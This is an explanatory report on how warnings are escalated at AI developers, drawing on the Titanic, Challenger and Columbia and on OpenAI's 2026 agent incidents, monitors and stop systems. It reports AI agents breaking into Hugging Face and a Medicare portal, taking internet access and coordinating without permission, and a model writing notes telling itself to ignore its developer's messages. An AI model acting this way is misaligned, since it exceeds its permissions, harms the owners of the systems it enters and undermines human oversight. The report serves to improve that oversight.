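# Incident escalation, verified receipt and out-of-band confirmation in AI organisations

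## What a warning must pass through to be acted on

Incident escalation means passing a warning from whoever first notices a danger to someone with the authority or expertise to deal with it. An incident is an event that has caused harm or shown a danger and needs a response outside routine work. A warning is a message that harm has happened or may happen, sent so that someone else will act. At a company that develops advanced AI, the incident may be a model doing things its makers never intended, and the warning may have to cross several teams, or leave the company, before it reaches someone who can act on it.

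The problem is much older than AI. On the evening of 14 April 1912 the steamship *Mesaba* sent the *Titanic* a wireless report of heavy pack ice and many large icebergs, with the latitudes and longitudes between which they lay. The report reached the *Titanic*'s wireless room at 9.40 p.m. and stayed there. According to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in its *Account of Ship's Journey across the Atlantic*, the operator had been busy with passengers' messages since eight o'clock, and probably failed to see what this one meant and put it aside until he had time. Captain Smith, who had acknowledged ice reports from two other ships earlier that day, never received the *Mesaba*'s. The ship struck an iceberg at 11.40 p.m. The inquiry's *Report of a Formal Investigation* (Mersey, 1912) places the collision inside the rectangle that the *Mesaba* had described.

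The loss of the ship can't be attributed to the mislaid message from the *Mesaba*, which never reached the bridge. The inquiry said only that it would "perhaps" have affected the navigation. Other warnings had reached Captain Smith, and he and at least three of his officers already knew that they were entering a region of ice. He could have kept well to the south or cut his speed as night approached, but the inquiry noted, under the heading *Action That Should Have Been taken*, that he did neither. The court blamed the loss on excessive speed.

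### Seven stages

On a simple count, seven things have to go right between a danger and a decision.

1. Someone notices. This need not be anyone on the staff: OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which the developer of ChatGPT describes its safety procedures, counts users, regulators and the press among the possible sources of a first report, beside employees and automated monitoring.
2. Someone recognises that it matters. On the afternoon before the collision the *Titanic*'s operator handled a report of two large icebergs from the *Amerika*, which had addressed it to an office in Washington. He apparently treated it as a telegram to forward, and as far as the inquiry could establish no officer ever heard of it.
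3. Someone sends a warning. The *Titanic*'s second officer, Lightoller, had worked out in his head that the ship would be near the ice by 9.30 p.m. He then talked with the captain for half an hour, partly about how to spot icebergs, and did not mention the figure.
4. The message reaches the person who needs it. The *Mesaba*'s report got as far as the ship but not as far as the bridge.
5. That person reads it. In September 2025 the Australian telephone company Optus emailed the government about failed calls to the national emergency number. It used an address that the department had retired a week earlier, and the emails lay unread for more than a day, as Muzaffar (2025), in *Australia’s telecom company sent outage alerts to wrong emails*, reported. Optus wrote that it had already fixed the fault, so the mistake held up the government's response and not the repair.
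6. The reader believes it, and takes it to be as serious as it is. The first Optus email spoke of ten affected calls. More than 600 had failed, and three people died. A reader who believed every word would still have thought too little of it.
7. Someone decides what to do. Captain Smith had the knowledge and the authority, and kept his speed.

Suppose that each stage succeeds 95 times out of 100, and that success at one stage has no bearing on success at the next. The chance that all seven succeed is then

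0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70.

If a warning must pass through seven stages and each works 95% of the time, about three warnings in ten are lost, even though each stage would look reliable on its own. The 95% is an invented figure, but it illustrates how quickly small losses add up. For 95% of warnings to get all the way through, each stage would have to work about 99.3% of the time. Repairs help most at the weakest stage. Making one of the seven stages perfect raises the total only from 70% to about 74%. But if one stage works half the time and the other six work 95% of the time, only 37% of warnings get through, and bringing the weak stage up to 95% nearly doubles that.

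The stages probably don't fail independently. An overworked operator, for example, is likely to misjudge a message, delay it and forget it on the same evening. If seven stages each fail for 5% of warnings, about 70% of warnings get through when the failures are independent. The share could be as high as 95% if every stage fails on the same warnings, or as low as 65% if no warning fails at more than one stage. Because failures are likely to cluster, more than 70% would probably get through, but it also matters which warnings are lost.

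Suppose nine warnings in ten are of a familiar kind and pass each stage 99% of the time, while the tenth is of a new kind and passes each stage only 59% of the time. The average at every stage is still 95%. About 84% of all warnings now get through all seven stages, which is better than before, but only about one in forty of the unfamiliar ones does (0.59⁷ ≈ 0.025). An organisation that tests its stages one at a time, with ordinary messages, would see the 95% and miss this problem. The unfamiliar warnings are the ones for an AI developer to worry about, because new models often behave in unfamiliar ways.

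### Who handles a warning inside an AI developer

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code or opening web pages. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and developers commonly run one before releasing a model. An automated monitor is software that searches a model's activity for signs of trouble and sends an automatic warning, called an alert, when it finds them.

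OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three phases. During research, the company confines the model to closed-off test environments. During internal deployment, it tests the model's behaviour and monitors it closely. During external deployment, it makes the model available to the public. A monitor or a researcher will usually be the first to notice a problem during research, but after release it may well be a customer.

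The research teams that run training and evaluations are closest to the event. They know what a given test should look like, so they are good judges of whether something is odd, but a halt would interrupt their own work. Security staff take turns as on-call responder, the person who must answer alerts during a given period, including nights and weekends. Safety and alignment teams study whether models behave as people intend ("alignment") and investigate when they do not.

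Software now does much of the work in the early stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a layer of monitoring at OpenAI that inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. It passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the agent's actions and available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. In September 2026, a model in training gained internet access it should not have had. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. These are OpenAI's own figures for a single case that went well. Such speed helps with noticing, sending and reading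 a warning, but less with believing it and deciding what to do, which still depend on how the responder interprets the alert.

OpenAI sends its most serious alerts, those about likely breaches of critical security boundaries, to its safety, security and research teams. Involving all three makes sense because agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of "safety" and "security" incident, and recognising it can take specialists from several teams. OpenAI acknowledged this in its technical report on the July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face. The company also keeps separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, so each group may think a strange event is the other's responsibility.

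The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, sits above these teams. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for the most dangerous capabilities, this group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees the decisions. So even when the advisory group has a correct and complete warning, it still needs an executive to act on it. That arrangement suits deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but it looks less suited to stopping an agent overnight.

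Each handover also adds stages. If an on-call responder cannot settle a matter and passes it to an executive, the message has to be sent, delivered, read and believed again. That makes eleven stages instead of seven, and if each stage passes on 95% of the warnings that reach it, only 57% get through all eleven.

### Who may need to hear outside the company

The first outsiders to consider are the people whose systems or data an agent has touched, followed by the suppliers of any software whose flaws it used. In the July 2026 case, these were Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what had happened.

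A single warning may have to reach many parts of government. A cyber agency defends networks and can warn other possible victims, a regulator enforces particular laws, and the police investigate crimes. Some countries also have AI safety institutes, public bodies that specialise in the risks of AI systems. When OpenAI reported that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare statistics portal in Australia, word eventually passed from the agency that ran the portal to the country's signals directorate, its cyber security coordinator, its AI Safety Institute and several ministers' offices, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

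These outsiders can each do something the developer cannot. The owner of a system can change its passwords and search its own records, and a supplier can repair a flaw for all its customers. But usually only the developer can switch off the agent, so the warning must still be escalated within the developer.

### Escalation, notification, public disclosure and whistleblowing

People often confuse these acts, and an invented incident helps to distinguish them. A researcher at a company named Larkfield checks on an overnight evaluation and sees that an agent has logged in to a hospital's appointment system with a password it found online. She pages the on-call responder, which means sending an urgent message that must be answered at any hour. The responder has no authority to stop the evaluation and calls the head of security, who does. This call is an escalation because it passes the warning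 to someone who can decide.

The same morning, Larkfield telephones the hospital, which needs to change the password and find out what the agent saw. Larkfield also files a report with a regulator that has a legal right to one. Both are examples of notification, which goes to someone affected or entitled to know. A month later, the company publishes an account of the episode on its website for anyone to read, which is public disclosure.

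In a different version of the story, the head of security stops the evaluation, but Larkfield's managers decide never to tell the hospital about it. The researcher disagrees and reports the matter to the state's attorney general. This is whistleblowing, because she has gone around the managers responsible.

The four messages might contain the same facts, but none can replace another because the sender wants each recipient to do something different. The hospital won't learn from a post on Larkfield's website that it should change its password unless someone there happens to read it, and calling the hospital does not stop the agent.

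OpenAI's procedures separate escalation from disclosure. Under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, set out in September 2026, employees can flag cases in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. Safety and alignment teams investigate before the company decides whether to publish a case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that any employee may ask for a case to be made public, but technical staff make the final decision. An Australian ministerial staffer's email, quoted by Information Age, cited news reports that OpenAI would publish within six business days when an incident was ready for disclosure and within twelve when it needed a minor investigation. That pace may be reasonable for informing the public, but it would be far too slow for stopping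 an agent.

The sender of a warning rarely has the full story when the news would be most useful. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had held back in the Medicare case because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since concluded it was better to inform people "even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

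The line between escalation and whistleblowing is less clear than the Larkfield story suggests. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to raise AI safety concerns in the ordinary course of work, but also lets them go at any time to the company's Compliance team or to an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line. Compliance then checks with subject experts whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. The policy treats this as escalation, even though an employee who uses the anonymous line because her manager dismissed her concern is going around him. AIWI, an outside group concerned with whistleblowing at AI companies, welcomed Compliance's central role because it had worried about conflicts of interest when the legal team was heavily involved, but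 found it unclear whether the experts would come from inside or outside the company.

The route is also not designed for emergencies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days but sets no comparable target for AI safety concerns.

Staff may go to an outside authority, such as a regulator or a law enforcement agency, without telling OpenAI first, and the company promises not to retaliate against those who do so in good faith. Going to the press is riskier. According to the same policy, the law in the European Union may protect a person who makes a concern public only if an earlier report, inside the company or to an authority, brought no appropriate action within the legal time limit; if the person reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest; or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence.

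## Escalation: triggers, severity levels and who may decide

The person who sees an alert at night rarely has the authority to halt an expensive training run, so AI developers have to pass warnings from one person to another. An escalation procedure sets out in writing, in advance, when a warning must be passed on, to whom and how fast. A full procedure has seven parts: a trigger, a severity level, a named first responder, a time limit, an incident commander, a statement of decision rights and a rule for closing the incident. If any part is missing, somebody has to improvise it during the incident.

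### The parts of a procedure

A trigger is an event that obliges someone to escalate. It should be observable, meaning that two people looking at the same screen would agree on whether it had happened. "Escalate if an agent uses a password that nobody gave it" meets this test, but "Escalate serious anomalies" doesn't, because the reader must first decide what is serious. After the Hugging Face incident, the security advisory firm IANS recommended that companies set thresholds of this kind for scanning, unauthorised access, use of credentials and attempts to bypass controls, and decide beforehand how to isolate the agent (*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, 2026). It also advised them to compare records across an agent's sessions, since some activity looks suspicious only in combination. Some triggers therefore have to be based on counts,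 because one agent probing a file server may be noise, but a fifth in the same week probably isn't.

The severity level determines who must be told of an incident and how quickly. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes agents that were building a spreadsheet together but could not open one another's files. They uploaded the workbook to a public website so that the others could download it. A faulty file set-up had encouraged this, and no attack was involved, but OpenAI now considers this type of event serious enough for P0, its top severity level. That makes sense if the level reflects the danger an event reveals as well as the damage it has done.

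A severity grade is useful only if it changes what people do. For misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, OpenAI plans thresholds for three responses that in effect set deadlines: containing the problem immediately, correcting it while training continues, and correcting it before the next run. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI's process for publishing cases, by contrast, puts the most complex ones on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable. An escalation procedure that did the same would be slowest when the danger was hardest to understand.

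Each shift should have one first responder, identified by name and phone number. When a page goes to a whole team, each member may assume that somebody else is handling it. If the responder does not answer within the time limit, the page goes to the next person. In its 2012 guide to handling computer security incidents, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggested trying the same contact again, waiting perhaps 15 minutes, then going up a level, and repeating this until someone responds.

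These waits add up, so the fourth person on the list gets the page after 45 minutes if the limit is 15 minutes, and after 15 minutes if the limit is 5. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the incident moves. Jeff Brown, a member of IANS's faculty, observed that OpenAI's agents took under 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrative control over several groups of machines. In an incident that fast, a company can probably tolerate a 45-minute delay, but not a delay until morning.

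The incident commander runs the response by assigning tasks, keeping track of what people have found and making sure someone informs those who need to know. The commander should not also repair the fault, because whoever does the repair will be too absorbed in it to do any of this.

Decision rights are a written statement of who may order a given action. At an AI developer, the important ones concern stopping a run and restarting it, and there is a good case for giving these to different people. A mistaken stop usually loses some hours of computing, and the company can reverse it. A mistaken decision to carry on may let an agent do something that nobody can reverse. Whoever is awake should therefore have the power to stop a run, however junior they are, while a restart can wait for someone senior. Restarts need the extra care. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July 2026, after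 dealing with one compromise of its systems, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

The last part is a rule for closing an incident, which states what must be true before people stand down and who confirms it. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all workloads that used the family of models behind the attack. OpenAI's technical report says they later found another copy still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. A sensible rule would have someone who wasn't involved in the shutdown check for anything still running before the commander declares the incident over.

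A responder escalates a warning upward when she lacks the authority to act, and sideways to a specialist when she lacks the knowledge to judge it. Confusing the two wastes time, because her manager may not understand the alert any better than she does, and a specialist may explain it well but have no power to stop anything. Strange behaviour by an AI agent often requires both authority and specialist knowledge, so it is better to call the executive and the specialist at the same time than to wait for the specialist's verdict first. Consulting a specialist should not transfer responsibility for the incident, which stays with the responder until someone else explicitly takes it.

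### From firefighting to software

Firefighters worked out much of this method. In 1970 a series of wildfires in southern California brought together crews from many agencies, which used different words for the same things, could not always reach one another by radio and had no agreed line of command. Over the next decade the agencies and the US Forest Service developed the Incident Command System in response. One incident commander sets the objectives, everyone else reports to a single supervisor, and each supervisor oversees about five people. The first qualified person to arrive takes command and keeps it until someone else formally takes over after a briefing, even if a more senior officer is already on the scene. The commander remains responsible for every job he or she has not delegated, so the same structure works for small and large fires.

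Separating command from rank is probably the most useful part for a company. A vice-president who joins an emergency call may outrank everyone else on it but know the least about what is going on. Unless the company has decided beforehand who is in command, people will start taking orders from both the vice-president and the engineer who has been running the response.

Google adapted the system for failures of its online services, and its engineers described the result in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) and a companion workbook (2018). A commander directs the response, only the operations team may change the affected system, and other people handle communication and planning. The engineers say a team should declare an incident if it needs a second team's help, if customers can see the problem, or if an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved it.

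Firefighters have little need for that test because they seldom have to argue about whether there is a fire. But when an AI agent behaves oddly during an evaluation designed to provoke odd behaviour, people can spend most of the available time arguing over whether anything is wrong, and incident command does not start until somebody settles the question.

*Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3*, which NIST published in April 2025 to replace its 2012 guide, organises incident response around the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It places assigning authority under governance, well before any incident, and makes response part of year-round risk management. NIST dropped much of the step-by-step advice because, it said, the details now change too often and vary too much between organisations for one fixed document. The guidance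 still includes escalating incidents "as needed" among its outcomes, but an AI developer could follow it and still have to decide when escalation is needed, who answers first and how long to wait.

### One alert at 3 a.m.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional company from the hospital example, is running an overnight evaluation. At 3 a.m. an alert fires because an agent has sent 200 requests to an internal file server. The agent's task does not obviously require the server, but agents try all sorts of things, and a badly written test script caused a similar alert last month. The on-call responder is a security engineer who joined eight weeks ago.

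Larkfield's procedure reads: "Staff should escalate serious anomalies to the appropriate team without undue delay." The responder looks at the alert at 3.04 and can't tell whether it is serious. At 3.20 she posts a question in the research team's chat channel, where everyone is asleep. She considers calling the head of research, but doesn't want to wake him over what may be another bad script. She doesn't know whether she may stop the evaluation, which has been running for two days. At 3.40 she goes back to bed, meaning to follow it up. A researcher sees the question at 9.15 and asks the colleague who designed the test. At 10.30 the colleague confirms that the agent had no business with that server and stops the run. Nobody has done anything absurd, but the agent has kept running for about seven and a half hours after the alert.

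In a precise procedure for Larkfield, the trigger is any contact between an agent and an internal system that is not on the list for the agent's test. Such contact is a severity 2 incident, so the responder must page the researcher on call for the evaluation. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the page goes to a second researcher. If nobody can account for the contact within 30 minutes of the alert, the incident becomes severity 1, the responder suspends the run, and the duty incident commander takes over. Only the head of safety may approve a restart, and must read a written explanation first.

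The responder again looks at the alert at 3.04. She checks the list, does not find the server on it, and at 3.08 pages the first researcher, who sleeps through it. The page moves to the second researcher at 3.18. She answers at 3.21 and finds nothing in the test's configuration to explain the requests. At 3.30 the responder suspends the run and calls the commander. The responder did not have to decide whether the anomaly was "serious", whom to wake or whether she was allowed to act, because she only had to check the list and follow the set times.

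The precise version can cause false alarms. Staff might learn at 11 a.m. that a colleague had added the server to the test the previous afternoon and forgotten to update the list. Larkfield would then have lost several hours of computing, and some of its staff would have lost sleep, over a clerical error. It would take many such nights to do as much harm as one real intrusion of seven and a half hours, but staff who have been through enough of them may start to answer more slowly.

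### OpenAI's plan of August 2026

OpenAI already had an escalation procedure when its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's governance framework, its AI Safety Incident Response Plan included steps for assessing whether an event counted as an incident, determining its severity and notifying the right teams. After the attack, OpenAI began adding a protocol specifically for misalignment, and it published an outline on 26 August.

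OpenAI's technical report lists these steps under "Changes made", but several were still plans. The company's blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mentions clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Someone who read only the post could easily conclude that the rules were finished. The technical report's more detailed wording supports the following division between finished and planned steps.

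| Part of the plan | Position in August 2026 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces | In operation, with 30 minutes as a goal | By late October, monitoring covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra |
| Round-the-clock pages for the most severe alerts | In operation | In a September case, a person began reviewing the alert within 18 minutes of the event |
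| Power of paged responders to end an experiment | In operation | Since November, a central system has cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction |
| Severity triggers for signs of misalignment | In development | By September, OpenAI considered at least one type of event grave enough for a P0 |
| A list of teams that must take part | Promised | By late October, top-priority alerts went to the security and training teams |
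| Decision rights over pausing work, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and restoring service | Promised | By November, research jobs involving agents required an approved safety case |
| Tools to halt every workload of a given type | In development | The November system can stop individual jobs |

The severity triggers are to cover attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and circumvention of another company's security controls. Each level will have its own prescribed response. OpenAI listed the decisions that need an owner but did not name the owners, which is a significant omission because a responder needs to know whom to call.

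OpenAI announced the expanded monitoring on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. According to SecurityWeek, it estimated that the monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. The company also expects responders to pause any activity they can't clear within 30 minutes.

The clearest progress since August has been in stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November and has deployed across its research infrastructure. Each job has an ID number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. When a monitoring system orders a stop, the job stops receiving model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI placed this control centrally rather than in the code of individual jobs because researchers constantly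 change that code. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose access to the model.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or program decides to stop the job. In the September case, a person took longer than that just to start looking, so most of the remaining delay is in noticing and deciding. OpenAI seems to have removed the human decision for one event. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

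Restarting has become more formal too. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. The company called this an aspiration at the time. Raj reports that by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case. Someone must therefore give written permission, which is at least part of a decision right.

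OpenAI wrote that if its late-August monitoring system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reported that when the company replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors switched on, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, over 30 hours before the breach. The company believes this would have given responders time to interrupt the agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

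This is a self-assessment based on OpenAI's own reconstruction of the incident, and no outside validation has been published. While investigating, OpenAI also improved its monitor's ability to find the types of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. If the deployed system benefited from that work, the replay is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch unfamiliar behaviour, but it is still good evidence that they would catch a close repeat.

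Responders who are paged may also decide not to stop a run. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by agents in an evaluation, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. Thirty hours' notice would have helped a great deal if the people paged had known to stop the agents, but perhaps very little if they had reasoned as their colleagues did in June.

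### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The best-known safety policies of the other large developers mainly cover what to do when tests show that a model has become dangerously capable, which is a slower kind of decision.

Anthropic came closest to an incident plan in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it has revised several times since. It promised to write and rehearse internal procedures for three emergencies: having to pause training because a model had reached a capability threshold, a security incident involving the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a severe weakness in the safeguards of a released model. A designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees the policy.

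Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets alert thresholds, which are test results that suggest a model is nearing a critical level of capability, rather than triggers for paging on-call staff. Reaching one leads to a response plan and review by internal councils. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 sorts models by risk and gives senior decision-makers final authority. Meta commits to stop developing any model in the highest risk category.

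These documents contain triggers, severity levels and decision rights that a committee can use to decide over several weeks whether to release a model. But none of them specifies who answers an alert at 3 a.m., how long that person has, or whether they may stop a run. The companies may well have such rules internally, since any firm with a large online service needs an on-call rota. OpenAI has published more because it had a public failure to explain, so how much each company has published is weak evidence about whose procedure works best.

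### Do fixed triggers beat judgement?

The Larkfield example suited fixed triggers because the company had foreseen the event. In such cases, they prevent delay because the responder does not have to weigh the evidence while half asleep or worry about looking foolish. She can point to the rule, and managers can check afterwards whether she followed it, which they can't easily do with an instruction to use good sense.

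Someone has to think of a trigger before it can be used. OpenAI's list of August 2026 covers getting past boundaries, coordinating without permission and defeating another company's security, and its agents had done all of these by the middle of July. Writing that list in April would have taken unusual foresight. Mediafax also reports a case that fits the list much less well, in which an unreleased model was inserting stray instructions into its own working notes, including one to ignore the developer's messages. This happened on 18 July, and OpenAI discovered it on 9 August.

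Some invented numbers show what the choice turns on. Suppose that staff with fixed triggers escalate 99% of the incidents that the company foresaw but only 10% of novel ones, because they take anything not on the list to be acceptable. Staff who rely on judgement alone escalate 80% of the foreseen incidents and 50% of the novel ones. If one incident in ten is novel, fixed triggers catch about 90% of all incidents and judgement 77%. Judgement comes out ahead only when novel incidents make up more than about 32% of the total:

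0.99(1 − *n*) + 0.10*n* = 0.80(1 − *n*) + 0.50*n*, so *n* = 0.19 / 0.59 ≈ 0.32.

A fire service may never get near that share, but an AI developer testing a new, more capable model might. The developer's novel incidents could also be the most harmful, which would lower the break-even point further.

A company can use observable triggers and still cover problems it did not foresee. The usual way is to add a catch-all trigger, which requires responders to escalate anything they cannot explain within a set time. Google's test includes one, since a problem still unsolved after an hour of analysis counts as an incident whatever its nature. A catch-all is as observable as any other trigger if the responder has to write the explanation down, because others can then check whether one exists when the time runs out.

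Escalation triggers need careful wording because people are good at explaining things. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other systems. Because they had this explanation, a rule to escalate unexplained activity might not have led them to escalate. A better rule would require escalation if the test's designers had not meant to allow the activity, or if nobody knew whether they had.

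Automated monitoring can also have a catch-all. OpenAI uses probes to inspect a model's internal activity, but it is not yet sure that they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. It therefore also sends a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag to the next layer, where another model reads it. This sampling is more likely to pick up misbehaviour that recurs. OpenAI identified 27 of the notes with stray instructions. If the probes had missed them all and each had an independent 5% chance of selection, the chance that at least one would reach the next layer is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%, compared with 5% for a single note.

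## Why warnings known to staff fail to reach decision-makers

A monitor can at best warn a member of staff. Two groups at OpenAI saw part of what its agents were doing in the weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July still did not have all the information. Research on organisations and the official reports on two space shuttle accidents point to four causes of such failures.

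| Cause | What the person holding the warning thinks | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to bring bad news | This is serious, but I would rather not be the one to say so | The person keeps quiet, waits or softens the message |
| Normalisation of anomalies | We have seen this before and nothing came of it | The person treats the event as routine |
| Split information | This is a bit odd | The facts that would make it alarming stay with another unit |
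| Burden of proof on the person warning | This is dangerous, and I have told them | The listener carries on until someone proves the danger |

Most of these cases look alike from outside, because a manager says afterwards that she did not know. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out what the staff who knew of the warning believed at the time and whom they told. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An anonymous hotline may help staff who are afraid to speak, but it does not help staff who no longer find the event unusual.

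### What research has found

Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser's *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970) reports a laboratory experiment in which each student learned that another participant, who had not yet arrived, should ring home at once for either very good or very bad news. The students mentioned good news more often and more fully than bad news. Those with bad news tended to pass on the request to ring home but leave out the reason. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". The students had not caused the bad news and had nothing to lose by delivering it, so discomfort alone seems enough to make people leave out part of a message.

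Employees also have something to lose by speaking up. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 34 of them (85%) remembered at least one time they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason, given by about three in ten, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. A quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared punishment. The sample is small, but the interviews are good evidence that silence is common. They don't show how often it hides a real danger, because nobody checked whether the unspoken concerns were well founded.

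The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years of studying NASA's documents and interviewing the people involved. She concluded that engineers and managers had sincerely come to see damage to a critical seal as acceptable, whereas many earlier accounts of the Challenger accident had blamed managers for knowingly risking the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. They analysed each new case of damage, found a margin of safety and flew again, and each safe return then counted as evidence that the damage was acceptable.

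Warnings can fail even when staff are neither frightened nor complacent, because the relevant information is split between organisations. In a 1976 study, the sociologist Barry Turner compared three British disasters and found that in each, different organisations held different pieces of information about the problem. One was the 1968 collision at Hixon level crossing, where an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer and 11 people died. The railway knew that the barriers came down about 24 seconds before a train arrived, and the transporter's crew knew that their load needed much longer than that to cross, but recognising the danger required both facts.

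The burden of proof decides what happens while the evidence is incomplete, as it nearly always is early in an incident. Two people may agree that there is a 10% chance that an AI agent is breaking into other systems and still disagree about what to do. If the rule is to carry on until someone shows that a break-in is more likely than not, the run continues. If the rule is to stop until someone shows that a break-in is very unlikely, it ends. The better rule depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance of a break-in, and suppose that a missed break-in would do 50 times as much harm as a needless stop. Stopping is then worthwhile when

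50*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* > 1/51 ≈ 0.02.

At those odds, proof is far too high a standard to require before stopping. The factor of 50 is invented, and a smaller ratio would justify waiting for more evidence.

### Challenger, 1986

Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas first damaged one on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. By January 1986 engineers had found damage in these joints after seven flights, all of which had landed safely. Those landings were weak evidence that the damage was safe to accept, because even if each damaged flight had carried a 5% chance of disaster, all seven would still have landed safely about 70% of the time.

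On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard that the night would be unusually cold. In a telephone conference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier launch. According to the June 1986 report of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, Marshall's managers attacked the reasoning, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One of them told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour, Thiokol recommended launching.

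Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected, testified that they had to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, whereas a contractor normally had to show that it was safe. They could not do so that night. The discussion of temperature had covered only the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern. When the commission included the flights with undamaged seals, it found that seals had been damaged on 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, and on every launch below that. The figures were already in the records, but nobody put them together in the few hours available.

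At the end of the conference a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke, although several Thiokol engineers still thought the launch was dangerous. Their silence looks like reluctance, but they may also have felt that they had nothing left to say after losing the argument.

Jesse Moore, who gave the final approval, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, never learned of the conference. Two Marshall managers told their centre's director about it at about five the next morning. They considered the matter settled at their level, and none of the three took it higher. The commission found that those who decided to launch did not know about the recent O-ring problems or Thiokol's first recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

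Vaughan's explanation accounts for the years before that evening better than for the evening itself. Normalisation can explain why NASA kept flying with a seal that did not work as designed. But on 27 January the engineers found the situation abnormal and said so. The demand for proof, and then the failure to tell anyone senior, stopped their warning.

### Columbia, 2003

A piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. Film showed the strike but not how much damage it had done. The engineers assessing the damage wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced three requests for such pictures.

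Two of the requests for images reached the military. The chair of a film-analysis group asked a shuttle manager for images on the second day of the flight, and a contractor's manager made a similar request by telephone a few days later. The NASA managers who received them approached Defense Department staff directly, outside the official route. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, learned of this and tried to find out whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images, but she did not ask the engineers assessing the damage. She heard of none and had the request cancelled on 22 January. NASA later assured the military that future requests would go through official channels.

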